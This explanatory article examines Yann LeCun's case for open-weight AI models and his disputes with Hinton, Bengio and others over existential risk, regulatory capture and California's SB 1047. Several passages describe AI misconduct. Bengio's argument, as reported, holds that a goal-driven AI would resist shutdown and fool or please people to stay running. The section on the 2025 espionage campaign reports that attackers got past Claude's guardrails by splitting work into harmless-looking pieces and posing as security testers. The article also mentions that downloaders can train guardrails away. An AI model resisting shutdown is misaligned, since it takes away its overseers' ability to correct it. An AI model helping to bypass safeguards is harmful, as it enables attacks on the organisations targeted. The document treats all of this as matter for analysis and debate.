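# Yann LeCun's case for open AI platforms against safety-motivated restrictions

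## The argument LeCun set out in 2023

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and in 2023 he was the company's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. That year Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun disagreed, and thought that a commonly proposed remedy, keeping powerful models inside a few companies, was the greater danger.

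LeCun's political argument is that AI models should be free to download, because otherwise a few companies will control what people read and know. His technical argument is that existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humans, is too small to justify restricting access to models. The political argument relies on the technical one, as LeCun more or less admits. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argued that society can live with some misuse of open models because the benefits are so large, but added that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off".

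### Weights, open weights and Llama 2

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of a closed model keeps this file private. Users send their questions to the developer's servers, and the developer sets the price and the rules and can change or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, anyone may download the file and run the model themselves.

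They may not even need special equipment. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that the program stored each weight in as few as four bits, so a model with 7 billion weights fitted into a normal computer's memory.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need an account to use it. Some leading companies block whole countries from their services, according to *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*, but people there can still run a model they have downloaded. A downloader can also keep one version and run it again years later. Scientists who want to repeat an analysis value this, though *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cautions that an exact repeat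 may also depend on the same software, hardware and settings. Most important for LeCun's argument, a downloader can train the model further on texts of their own choosing, changing its language, knowledge and opinions. They can also train away its guardrails, the limits meant to stop it from doing harmful things.

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires more than this. In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, published a version for AI in October 2024 that requires the code, the weights and information about the training data. Many releases that companies advertise as open source include little beyond the weights.

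Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, shows the difference. Businesses and researchers could use it free of charge, but Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, drew attention to terms aimed at rivals. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*:

- a company with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse;
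- nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model;
- users had to obey a list of banned uses, which ran from malware and weapons to the operation of critical infrastructure;
- Meta could end the agreement if a user broke it, and the user then had to delete the model.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed Llama 2's release but asked Meta to stop calling the model open source, since an open-source licence may not exclude particular users or fields of work. Meta also kept the training data to itself, as Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative* noted. The missing data matter little to anyone who only wants to adapt the model. They matter more for LeCun's wish, expressed in the same profile, that assistants should be transparent, because nobody outside Meta could check what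 Llama 2 had learned from.

### The openness argument

LeCun made the argument piecemeal, in interviews and talks. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People will come to get most of their information through AI assistants, in place of search engines and websites.
2. Every assistant is biased, because whoever trains it chooses its data and its rules.
3. If the good assistants are all closed, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China will make those choices for everyone.
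4. People therefore need many assistants with different slants, for the same reason that a democracy needs a diverse press.
5. Very few organisations can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so many assistants can exist only if somebody publishes a base model that others can adapt cheaply.

It follows that the base models have to be open platforms, his phrase for freely available models on which others build.

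The first premise is a forecast. LeCun asked Fast Company Middle East to imagine people who no longer go to Google or Facebook and simply talk to an assistant. Gupta, in *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*, reports a talk in which he compared future assistants to the internet, as infrastructure that everyone shares. In December 2023, in CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development*, he said such systems would hold "the repository of all human knowledge and culture" and that a small number of West Coast companies must not control them. He had told Steven Levy of WIRED much the same. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, a report on that interview, pointed out that Meta is a big West Coast company too. (In both interviews LeCun spoke only of the West Coast; he added China later.)

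Few people would dispute LeCun's premise that AI models are biased. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes how a model's makers build values into it through the training data, later training that shapes its behavior, and limits on its use. LeCun infers that looking for one unbiased assistant is hopeless. Democracies have dealt with bias in newspapers by letting papers with different owners and politics compete, so that readers can compare them, rather than by appointing a single, perfectly fair one.

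The comparison with newspapers is good but imperfect. Rival newspapers send out their own reporters, whereas a hundred assistants built on one base model all start from what that model learned, including errors that nobody thought to correct. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, given to the US Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, LeCun (2023) made this problem worse by recommending an open model as an industry standard, in place of dozens of companies each building their own. He also told the senators that open release would help keep the leading models American, so that they "represent and share our values". This conflicts with the aim of having many assistants with many values unless cheap adaptation can change a model's values as well as its vocabulary, and LeCun offered the senators no evidence that it can.

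In the same document, LeCun conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced", a point his later critics could use. He did not specify which models he meant. By March 2024, he was calling the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### Whether free weights spread power

Even if all five premises hold, publishing weights might still leave power where it was, an objection David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised in 2023. Training a base model takes vast amounts of computing power and data, and a handful of firms have both. Serving an assistant to millions of people takes more computing power, usually from the same firms, and a way to reach those people, such as a phone, a search page or a social network. Publishing weights doesn't change who has these resources. The company that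 publishes them may even end up stronger, because outsiders improve its technology for free. CBS News reported that Meta hoped thousands of independent developers would help it keep pace with Google and Microsoft.

Widder, Lee and another colleague later applied the objection to people running models on their own computers, where it should be weakest. They examined 7,681 accepted changes to the code of llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. They grant that local use lets more people take part. But individual volunteers' share of the changes fell from about 65 percent in the early quarters to about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over. Support for Nvidia's chips drew nearly twice as many changes as support for Apple's, which came second. In February 2026 llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open weights.

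This is good evidence about who controls the infrastructure, but weaker evidence about who controls the content. LeCun's best answer is about content, because his premises concern the power to decide what an assistant tells people. A university or government that adapts a downloaded model can decide its slant, whoever made the chips, just as a small newspaper that rents time on someone else's printing press still picks its own articles. The original developer also has no practical way to take the file back.

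Download data also support his case. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Since then, the share going to developers outside the top twenty has risen from about a fifth to more than half. The trend holds even when the researchers credit downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model, so repackaging alone cannot explain it.

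Other numbers in the study give his case less support. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent, and Longpre and colleagues think the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new concentration. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Downloads also only roughly indicate what people read, because the most popular files include image tools and text classifiers, and the count leaves out every closed assistant.

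The argument is weakest on the supply of new base models. Adapting a model is cheap but training a new base model is expensive, so each generation of open assistants has to wait for a rich company or state to publish one. LeCun's conclusion requires these releases to continue, but none of his five premises gives anyone a reason to make them.

### Why LeCun called extinction fears overblown

LeCun told CBS that AI was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid strike or a global nuclear war. Taylor (2023) reports in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that he called the idea "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris in June 2023. By October he was also accusing those who wanted safety rules of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve particular firms at the public's expense.

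LeCun's argument starts with the claim that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans care about rank, he argues, because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies. He told TIME that orangutans are clever too, but they are not social and have no desire to dominate anybody. He also argues that the cleverest humans don't usually end up in charge, and Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* quotes his remark that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. In his view, engineers will simply leave the drive to dominate out of AI systems.

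Bengio's reply does not assume that an AI system wants power. He gave it in June 2023 to Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed him, LeCun and two other scientists for the Canadian outlet The Hub. Bengio argued that a system with almost any goal can reach it only if it keeps running, so staying switched on becomes useful to it. Anyone who might switch it off is then an obstacle, and it becomes useful for the system to control its surroundings, including people, by pleasing or fooling them. For example, if a system whose only goal is to run a warehouse at the lowest cost can plan far enough ahead, its own shutdown counts as a failure. Bengio added that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, so the goal will probably be slightly wrong to begin with.

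The orangutan example does not answer Bengio's argument. LeCun answers it instead with a different design for AI, in which fixed objectives would make harmful outputs impossible. He told Griffiths that nobody had built it yet and that he did not know if it would work. Bengio's argument shows that self-preservation would be useful to a machine that plans towards a goal, but not that every capable machine will plan this way, or that training cannot produce one that accepts being switched off.

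Some humans do want to dominate. In an interview published by the journalist Billy Perrigo, the interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if such a person programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun said it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with the good systems acting as police. The interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, while nobody would have one in a world of open models. LeCun replied that people in the United States can buy guns, yet the police keep their legal monopoly. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call for a pause in AI development, drew the opposite lesson from the United States. He told Griffiths that some Americans carry out mass shootings, and that he did not want to see what they would ask a superintelligent machine to do.

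LeCun's next reason was that the technology was weak. He told the Senate committee that a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could do. He told the Financial Times that language models could not plan or truly reason, and that no AI system could match a cat at learning. In June 2023 he bet that existing kinds of language models, which write one word after another, would disappear within five years.

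LeCun was describing the machines of 2023, and his description fits them better than it fits their successors. The warnings were about later machines, which LeCun agreed would eventually outsmart people. Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if such machines were 20 years off, given how slowly governments have acted on climate change. He had changed his mind because the recent advances had come from more computing power and more data, with no new science. That makes it less reassuring that some breakthroughs are still missing.

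LeCun also compared asking how to make superhuman AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. He said engineers would improve AI step by step, in computers with an off switch, and would drop any design that proved dangerous, as they dropped nuclear-powered cars. In a note on this passage, TIME's editors pointed out that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one left nearly all of humanity alive. The analogy assumes that the worst AI failure would be survivable too, which is the point in dispute.

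Tegmark doubted that companies would stop voluntarily. He said drug makers had once asked for the same trust, and governments made them prove their products safe only after a series of scandals. LeCun told Griffiths that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and his company released Llama 2 a month later. He could fairly say that an unsafe system does little damage if it is weak, but that defence becomes less convincing as systems grow more capable.

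The off switch is also hard to reconcile with his case for open release. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre, but once copies of the weights are on thousands of private machines, nobody can switch them all off, or ground them as a regulator grounds a faulty aircraft. Careful engineering also takes time, but the NonZero Newsletter argues that open release speeds up a technology that societies already need time to adapt to.

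### The Munk Debate

The two sides met in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, though the two agreed on little. LeCun expected superhuman machines and thought people would make them docile. Mitchell saw no sign that such machines would arrive soon, and told Griffiths that society's many layers of institutions would absorb the shocks AI might bring.

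Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience backed the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 64 percent backed it and 36 percent opposed it, so LeCun and Mitchell won by a swing of three points, the figure given in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). The percentages come from von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and a reader's comment there. Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, first gave the final count as 61 to 39, and the reader supplied the organisers' updated figures.

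The voting system broke down at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second ballot by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people answered. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that was the net shift, and more people may have switched in both directions. With an unknown number of replies, a shift that small could easily be due to chance. At the start, 92 percent had said they were open to changing their minds, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted at the end still thought AI research was an existential threat.

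## The regulatory capture charge and the disputes with Hinton and Bengio, 2023 and 2024

At the Munk Debate, LeCun argued that Bengio and Tegmark were wrong about the danger of AI. The British government later called a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. By October, LeCun was also arguing that the leading AI companies were using the summit and fears like Bengio's and Tegmark's to obtain rules that would eliminate their open competitors.

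### The exchanges of October and November 2023

The quarrel began on Facebook, where LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. Bengio answered in the comments. According to VentureBeat, he said that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI systems safe, and he likened releasing them openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that engineers should design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, that plenty of money was already going into this work, and that AI, unlike weapons, is meant to enhance human intelligence. Bengio conceded that no policy would eliminate the risk, but thought that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the harm.

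LeCun then repeated the accusation to the Financial Times. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said of those calling for controls on AI research. He blamed the "superiority complex" of leading companies that thought only they could develop AI safely.

On 29 October Tegmark wrote on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research. If they succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei.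 This seems to be a mistake, because the post as reproduced by DailyAI names Amodei.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a cruder version of the charge that week. He told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton answered on 31 October that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's theory. LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun called them useful to the lobbyists without claiming that they had anything to gain.

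LeCun was less consistent about the company leaders. On the same day he posted that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat also quotes him as saying that he hadn't used the word "lying", and that some of these leaders were "genuinely worried", though wrong. In another post, archived on Hugging Face, he wrote that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

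Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture in a CNBC interview, republished by NBC Chicago as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed misinformation and other near-term harms, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling future systems, and said he didn't want to wait until the eve of something dangerous to start discussing regulation. This is a reason to regulate early, but it doesn't address whether the rules would happen to suit Google.

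Bengio replied on 2 November in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said that LeCun could not know that AI was safe, because nobody knew. But he called the concentration of power "the number two problem", after existential risk, and advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as to companies. He and LeCun both worried about concentrated power, but disagreed about whether open weights were the solution.

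### Weights and nuclear weapons

In an exchange recorded in Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, LeCun asked on X whether Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." LeCun answered that AI was designed to make humanity smarter and not to "wipe out entire cities". Hinton repeated the comparison in a speech in Toronto in February 2024, saying that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain, because bad actors could then train the models further for harmful purposes (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*).

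Hinton has also made a better comparison, between weights and the fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) that a bomb needs. Most groups can't build a bomb because obtaining the material is too expensive. In AI the expensive step is training the base model, and a company that publishes the weights has done that step for everybody, including people who want to train away the guardrails. LeCun's reply is weaker here too, because uranium also runs power stations, and those peaceful uses don't settle whether shops should sell it.

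Hinton's comparison with plutonium fails in other ways. Physicists know how much plutonium makes a bomb and what the bomb will do, whereas nobody in 2023 had shown that any released model could help kill large numbers of people. Hinton was therefore assuming the danger that he and LeCun were arguing about. Restricting plutonium also deprives the public of very little, while restricting language models would take a useful tool from millions of people. And a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them, whereas one bomb can't protect a city from another. LeCun relied on this difference when he said that good AI systems would police bad ones.

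Bengio pointed out in mid-2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that a majority of well-behaved AI systems might not be able to stop harmful ones if attackers have an advantage over defenders. For example, an attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once. People would die while the defenders looked for a cure, and the well-behaved systems might not find one in time.

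Bengio's case against open weights does not depend on the nuclear comparison. He accepted that people misuse closed models too, but argued that attackers can find weaknesses much more easily in an open model. Its developer also cannot fix copies already released, whereas the owner of a closed model can fix it for every user. He then asked whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, expecting the answer to be no. But GenBank, the US government's public database of genetic sequences, has long carried the smallpox genome. Publication has so far been tolerable because making a virus from its sequence is hard, which suggests that the risk of releasing weights also depends on what else an attacker would need.

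He also conceded that open release might at present do more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study the models. He objected to future releases, and to letting company bosses rather than elected governments decide when to stop them.

LeCun answered that secrecy concentrates power. He wrote that people change jobs and ideas travel, so in a free market a closed laboratory must either open up or fall behind. On this view, only a law could make the concentration permanent, which helps explain why he accepted rules for finished products but opposed rules for research, especially limits on computing power. He replied "Exactly" to a post saying that regulation modelled on nuclear weapons rules would protect technology companies from competition without preventing powerful AI.

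Bengio expected concentration either way, because the rising cost of training would leave only a few organisations able to build the best models. He wanted governments to make these organisations share their decisions with outside stakeholders and give trusted researchers controlled access to the models. This supervision wouldn't provide the variety of assistants LeCun wanted, because a well-supervised monopoly could still offer everyone the same assistant.

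### Marginal risk and the NTIA's finding

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. Asking about marginal risk is better than asking whether open weights are dangerous, which is too vague to test. In principle, researchers can estimate part of this risk by experiment. They give similar groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group uses a search engine, another uses a closed model, and a third uses an open model without its guardrails. The researchers then measure how much better the third group does than the others.

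LeCun made a similar argument informally, writing that a language model might save someone a little time over a search engine in finding instructions for a biological weapon, but asking whether that person would know how to do "the hard lab work that's required". This was a fair question about the models of 2023. A later model that could guide a novice through the lab work would change the answer, so the test has to be repeated as models improve.

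In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, conducted the review, took 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to show definitively either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended leaving the models then available unrestricted while the government watched for signs of danger.

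The agency wanted officials to track, among other things, how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones. This delay is useful to a regulator because a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model gives some warning before anyone can download it. But the agency admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after somebody had built or released a model with that ability, and Bengio's point about recall makes that a serious weakness. Each release also raises the baseline of what people "could already do", so a series of releases may add a lot in total even if each adds little.

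LeCun could cite the finding as showing no case for restrictions, and Bengio could point out that the government review had declined to rule them out. The finding was based on the evidence of mid-2024, so it is of little use in judging the models that followed.

### How a safety rule could favour large firms

Regulatory capture can happen without a conspiracy. Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget, which a large company can pay, but half of a $10 million budget, which would force a small company to close. A rule can also require something that only a closed developer can do, such as monitoring every user or switching off every copy of a model.

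LeCun's charge combines three claims that need different evidence:

- a safety rule would help the leading companies;
- those companies lobbied for it;
- their stated fears are insincere.

LeCun argued that safety-motivated restrictions would harm competition and that companies were lobbying for them, but he mostly disavowed the charge that people who warned of AI's dangers were insincere. His followers and Ng sometimes did suggest insincerity.

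OpenAI supplied some of the best evidence of a commercial motive. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, its most capable model, without explaining how it had built it. Sutskever told The Verge, in an interview excerpted on downes.ca, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". A month later, in a talk at Stanford, Sutskever (2023), in *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, repeated that competition was the current reason for secrecy and said that safety would replace it as models grew more capable. He also gave LeCun's argument for openness, that it prevents a few companies from holding all the power. In January 2025 Altman went further, saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). His statement suggests that OpenAI had not kept its methods secret mainly to protect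 the public.

These remarks show why OpenAI kept its own work secret, but not that it wanted the law to stop others from publishing theirs. Someone trying to spread false alarm would also have been unwise to tell reporters that safety wasn't yet the main reason for the secrecy. Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is better evidence of lobbying. He asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, though he said in the same hearing that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source work.

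The charge of insincerity is weak. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio was a university professor; neither had a product that a ban on open models would protect. If the industry were using fear of extinction as a strategy, the largest companies should have promoted that fear the most, but most of them played the risk down. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the fears to old panics about video games and the bicycle. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and stood to gain if the law protected OpenAI from competitors.

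The companies may still have exploited other people's honest fears, but the same suspicion applies to LeCun. The Decoder's report on the October posts suggested that Meta might make Llama a standard that other companies build on, as phone makers build on Google's Android, and then sell services around it. The report also defended LeCun, arguing that a researcher of his standing could work where he liked, so he probably believed what he said, and that he may have started Meta's open policy himself. Much the same defence applies to Amodei and Hassabis, who could also have found other work.

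### California's SB 1047

A 2024 California bill made it possible to check some of this. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to require developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, and the legislature passed it in late August. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who trained such a model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

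Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, prepare a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan with tests for "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the state attorney general could sue.

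Two provisions addressed common fears about open models. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so nobody had to build a remote switch into downloaded weights. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a form of the marginal risk test. This test was stricter than the NTIA's version because "elsewhere" did not include other models covered by the bill. A company therefore could not justify a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model, and the baseline could not rise with each new model.

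Open developers still had the harder task. The safety tests had to cover what people might do to a model after training, including training it further and removing its safeguards. A closed developer could rely on guardrails that its users could not remove, but a company planning to publish its weights had to show that the model was acceptably safe even without those guardrails. This treats the two kinds of release differently because they carry different risks, but it could well have led to fewer open releases.

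The argument that fixed costs favour the leading companies applies only weakly to SB 1047. A company had developer duties only if it spent more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on training a covered model further. The illustrative $5 million would be less than 5 percent of the spending in the first case, though it could be nearly half in the second. Critics also feared an indirect effect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that greater liability might discourage Meta from publishing weights, and that many start-ups depended on such releases. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worried that the bill would leave AI in even fewer hands, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. This is a reasonable version of LeCun's claim, and it depends on a prediction about how Meta would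 behave.

The lobbying claim fared worse, because most of the supposed beneficiaries opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) lists "a wide swath of Big Tech" among the critics, along with LeCun, Ng, venture capitalists and open-source groups. In a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should act instead. Wiener replied, in a statement summarised by Longterm Wiki, that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained many of them, and in August told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

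OpenAI, which LeCun accused of using safety to obtain regulation, fought the most serious safety bill proposed. A defender of LeCun could say that OpenAI wanted a federal licence because it expected to shape one, and disliked a state law that it couldn't shape. That is possible, but if anything, OpenAI's conduct supports a different complaint, that its leaders warned of catastrophe and then resisted a law meant to prevent one.

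Hinton and Bengio supported the bill to the end. California Compute quotes a September letter to Newsom in which, it says, they and current and former employees of leading AI companies argued that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm. In a response to Hinton's endorsement of an open letter, reported by VentureBeat, LeCun blamed the supporters' "distorted view" of AI on inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead" rather than on dishonesty.

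Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Like LeCun, he objected to regulating models by computing power, but for a different reason. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't mention open weights, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. LeCun's side got the veto it wanted, but Newsom's reasoning could justify regulating the small developers that SB 1047 had left alone.

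## Meta's retreat and LeCun's plan for a shared model, January 2025 to June 2026

After Newsom's veto, California would not stop anyone from publishing weights, but LeCun's argument also depends on someone continuing to publish good ones. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and many people concluded that China was overtaking the United States. LeCun wrote that the correct conclusion was "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He pointed out that DeepSeek had built on published work, including Meta's Llama models and PyTorch programming library, and that anyone could now build on DeepSeek's work.

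"Surpassing" was too strong, since OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and had already announced a better model. But R1 showed that an open developer other than Meta could follow close behind the leaders.

In February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris, LeCun called for open models that many countries would train together. He had already taken the idea to the UN Security Council and to Meta's leadership, where, he said later, it "didn't quite fly".

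### What happened to Llama

Meta was still the main Western publisher of open weights. It released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but not the largest, Behemoth, which it was still training. In July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had called open source the path forward for AI. Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

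At a Paris conference in July 2026, covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun said that Meta had spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals on language models. He said that with Meta stepping back from Llama, the West no longer had a credible open platform, which left Chinese models that a political decision could cut off overnight.

LeCun had once argued that in a free market a closed laboratory must either open up or fall behind. Meta was open, fell behind, and then closed up. Published weights are a public good in the economic sense, because people who paid nothing can use them as freely as the company that paid for the training. Markets usually supply too little of such goods, and Meta supplied some for a few years because it suited the company's interests. Users can keep the copies they already have, but the publisher can still stop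 releasing new models.

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, after 12 years. He founded AMI Labs in Paris, with a reported $1 billion of initial funding, to build world models, systems that predict what will happen in their surroundings. The name stands for "advanced machine intelligence", which he had already been using for this research at Meta. (He pronounces it like the French word for "friend", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records.)

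The move changes how much weight LeCun's interests deserve. Critics could once say that he was defending his employer's product, but he kept making the argument after his employer had dropped it. He now has a different stake, because AMI's value depends on language models being a dead end and on another design being better. LeCun says that design is also safer. AMI doesn't sell language models, so free ones would hardly hurt it.

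### The cyberattack dispute of November 2025

While still at Meta, LeCun repeated the charge of regulatory capture, this time against Anthropic. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

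Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for AI regulation. LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" to regulate open models out of existence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for regulatory advantage, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

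Outside experts gave LeCun some support. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to believe. Anthropic had admitted that Claude invented some login details, and she thought people would have had to correct such errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story plausible but probably overstated. Both were still concerned, because even partial automation makes attacks cheaper and easier to repeat. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but was alarmed by how far the AI had coordinated them.

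So "dubious" fairly describes the percentage but not the event. LeCun's claim that Anthropic was trying to frighten senators about open models is even weaker. Claude is a closed model, and a company with that aim would be unlikely to choose an attack that its own product had carried out. Anthropic didn't mention open weights or ask for a law in its account. It recommended better safeguards, better detection and more sharing of information about threats. It also promoted Claude as a tool for defenders, which served a more ordinary commercial interest.

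The attack complicates the case for both open and closed weights. The attackers got past Claude's guardrails by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be security testers, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the misuse. But Anthropic could see the attack on its own servers, and it banned the accounts and warned the victims within about ten days. If the attackers had run an equally capable open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no account to ban and would probably not have learned of the attack.

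### A design for controllable AI

LeCun admitted in 2023 that his preferred safe design did not exist yet. By 2026 he had described it in more detail. It begins with a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how such a system would plan. The user would specify a target state, and the system would search for a sequence of actions that it predicts will lead there. LeCun then adds guardrails that every plan must satisfy. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects this to make AI safe "by construction", much as careful engineering made aircraft safe.

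Written as mathematics, the system solves this problem before it acts:

> minimise C(sₙ) over the actions a₁, …, aₙ
>
> subject to sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) and gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0, for every step t and every guardrail i

Here s₀ is the present state, f is the world model, and C measures how far the final state is from what the user wanted. Each gᵢ is a guardrail, and a positive value means the plan would break it.

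Suppose a hospital robot cart must deliver medicine quickly, so C is the delivery time, and its one guardrail is to stay at least half a metre from people. The world model predicts that the waiting-room route will take 40 seconds but pass 0.2 metres from a patient, the corridor will take 60 seconds and leave one metre, and the service lift will take 90 seconds and leave two metres. The guardrail rules out the waiting room, so the cart takes the corridor, the faster of the two remaining routes.

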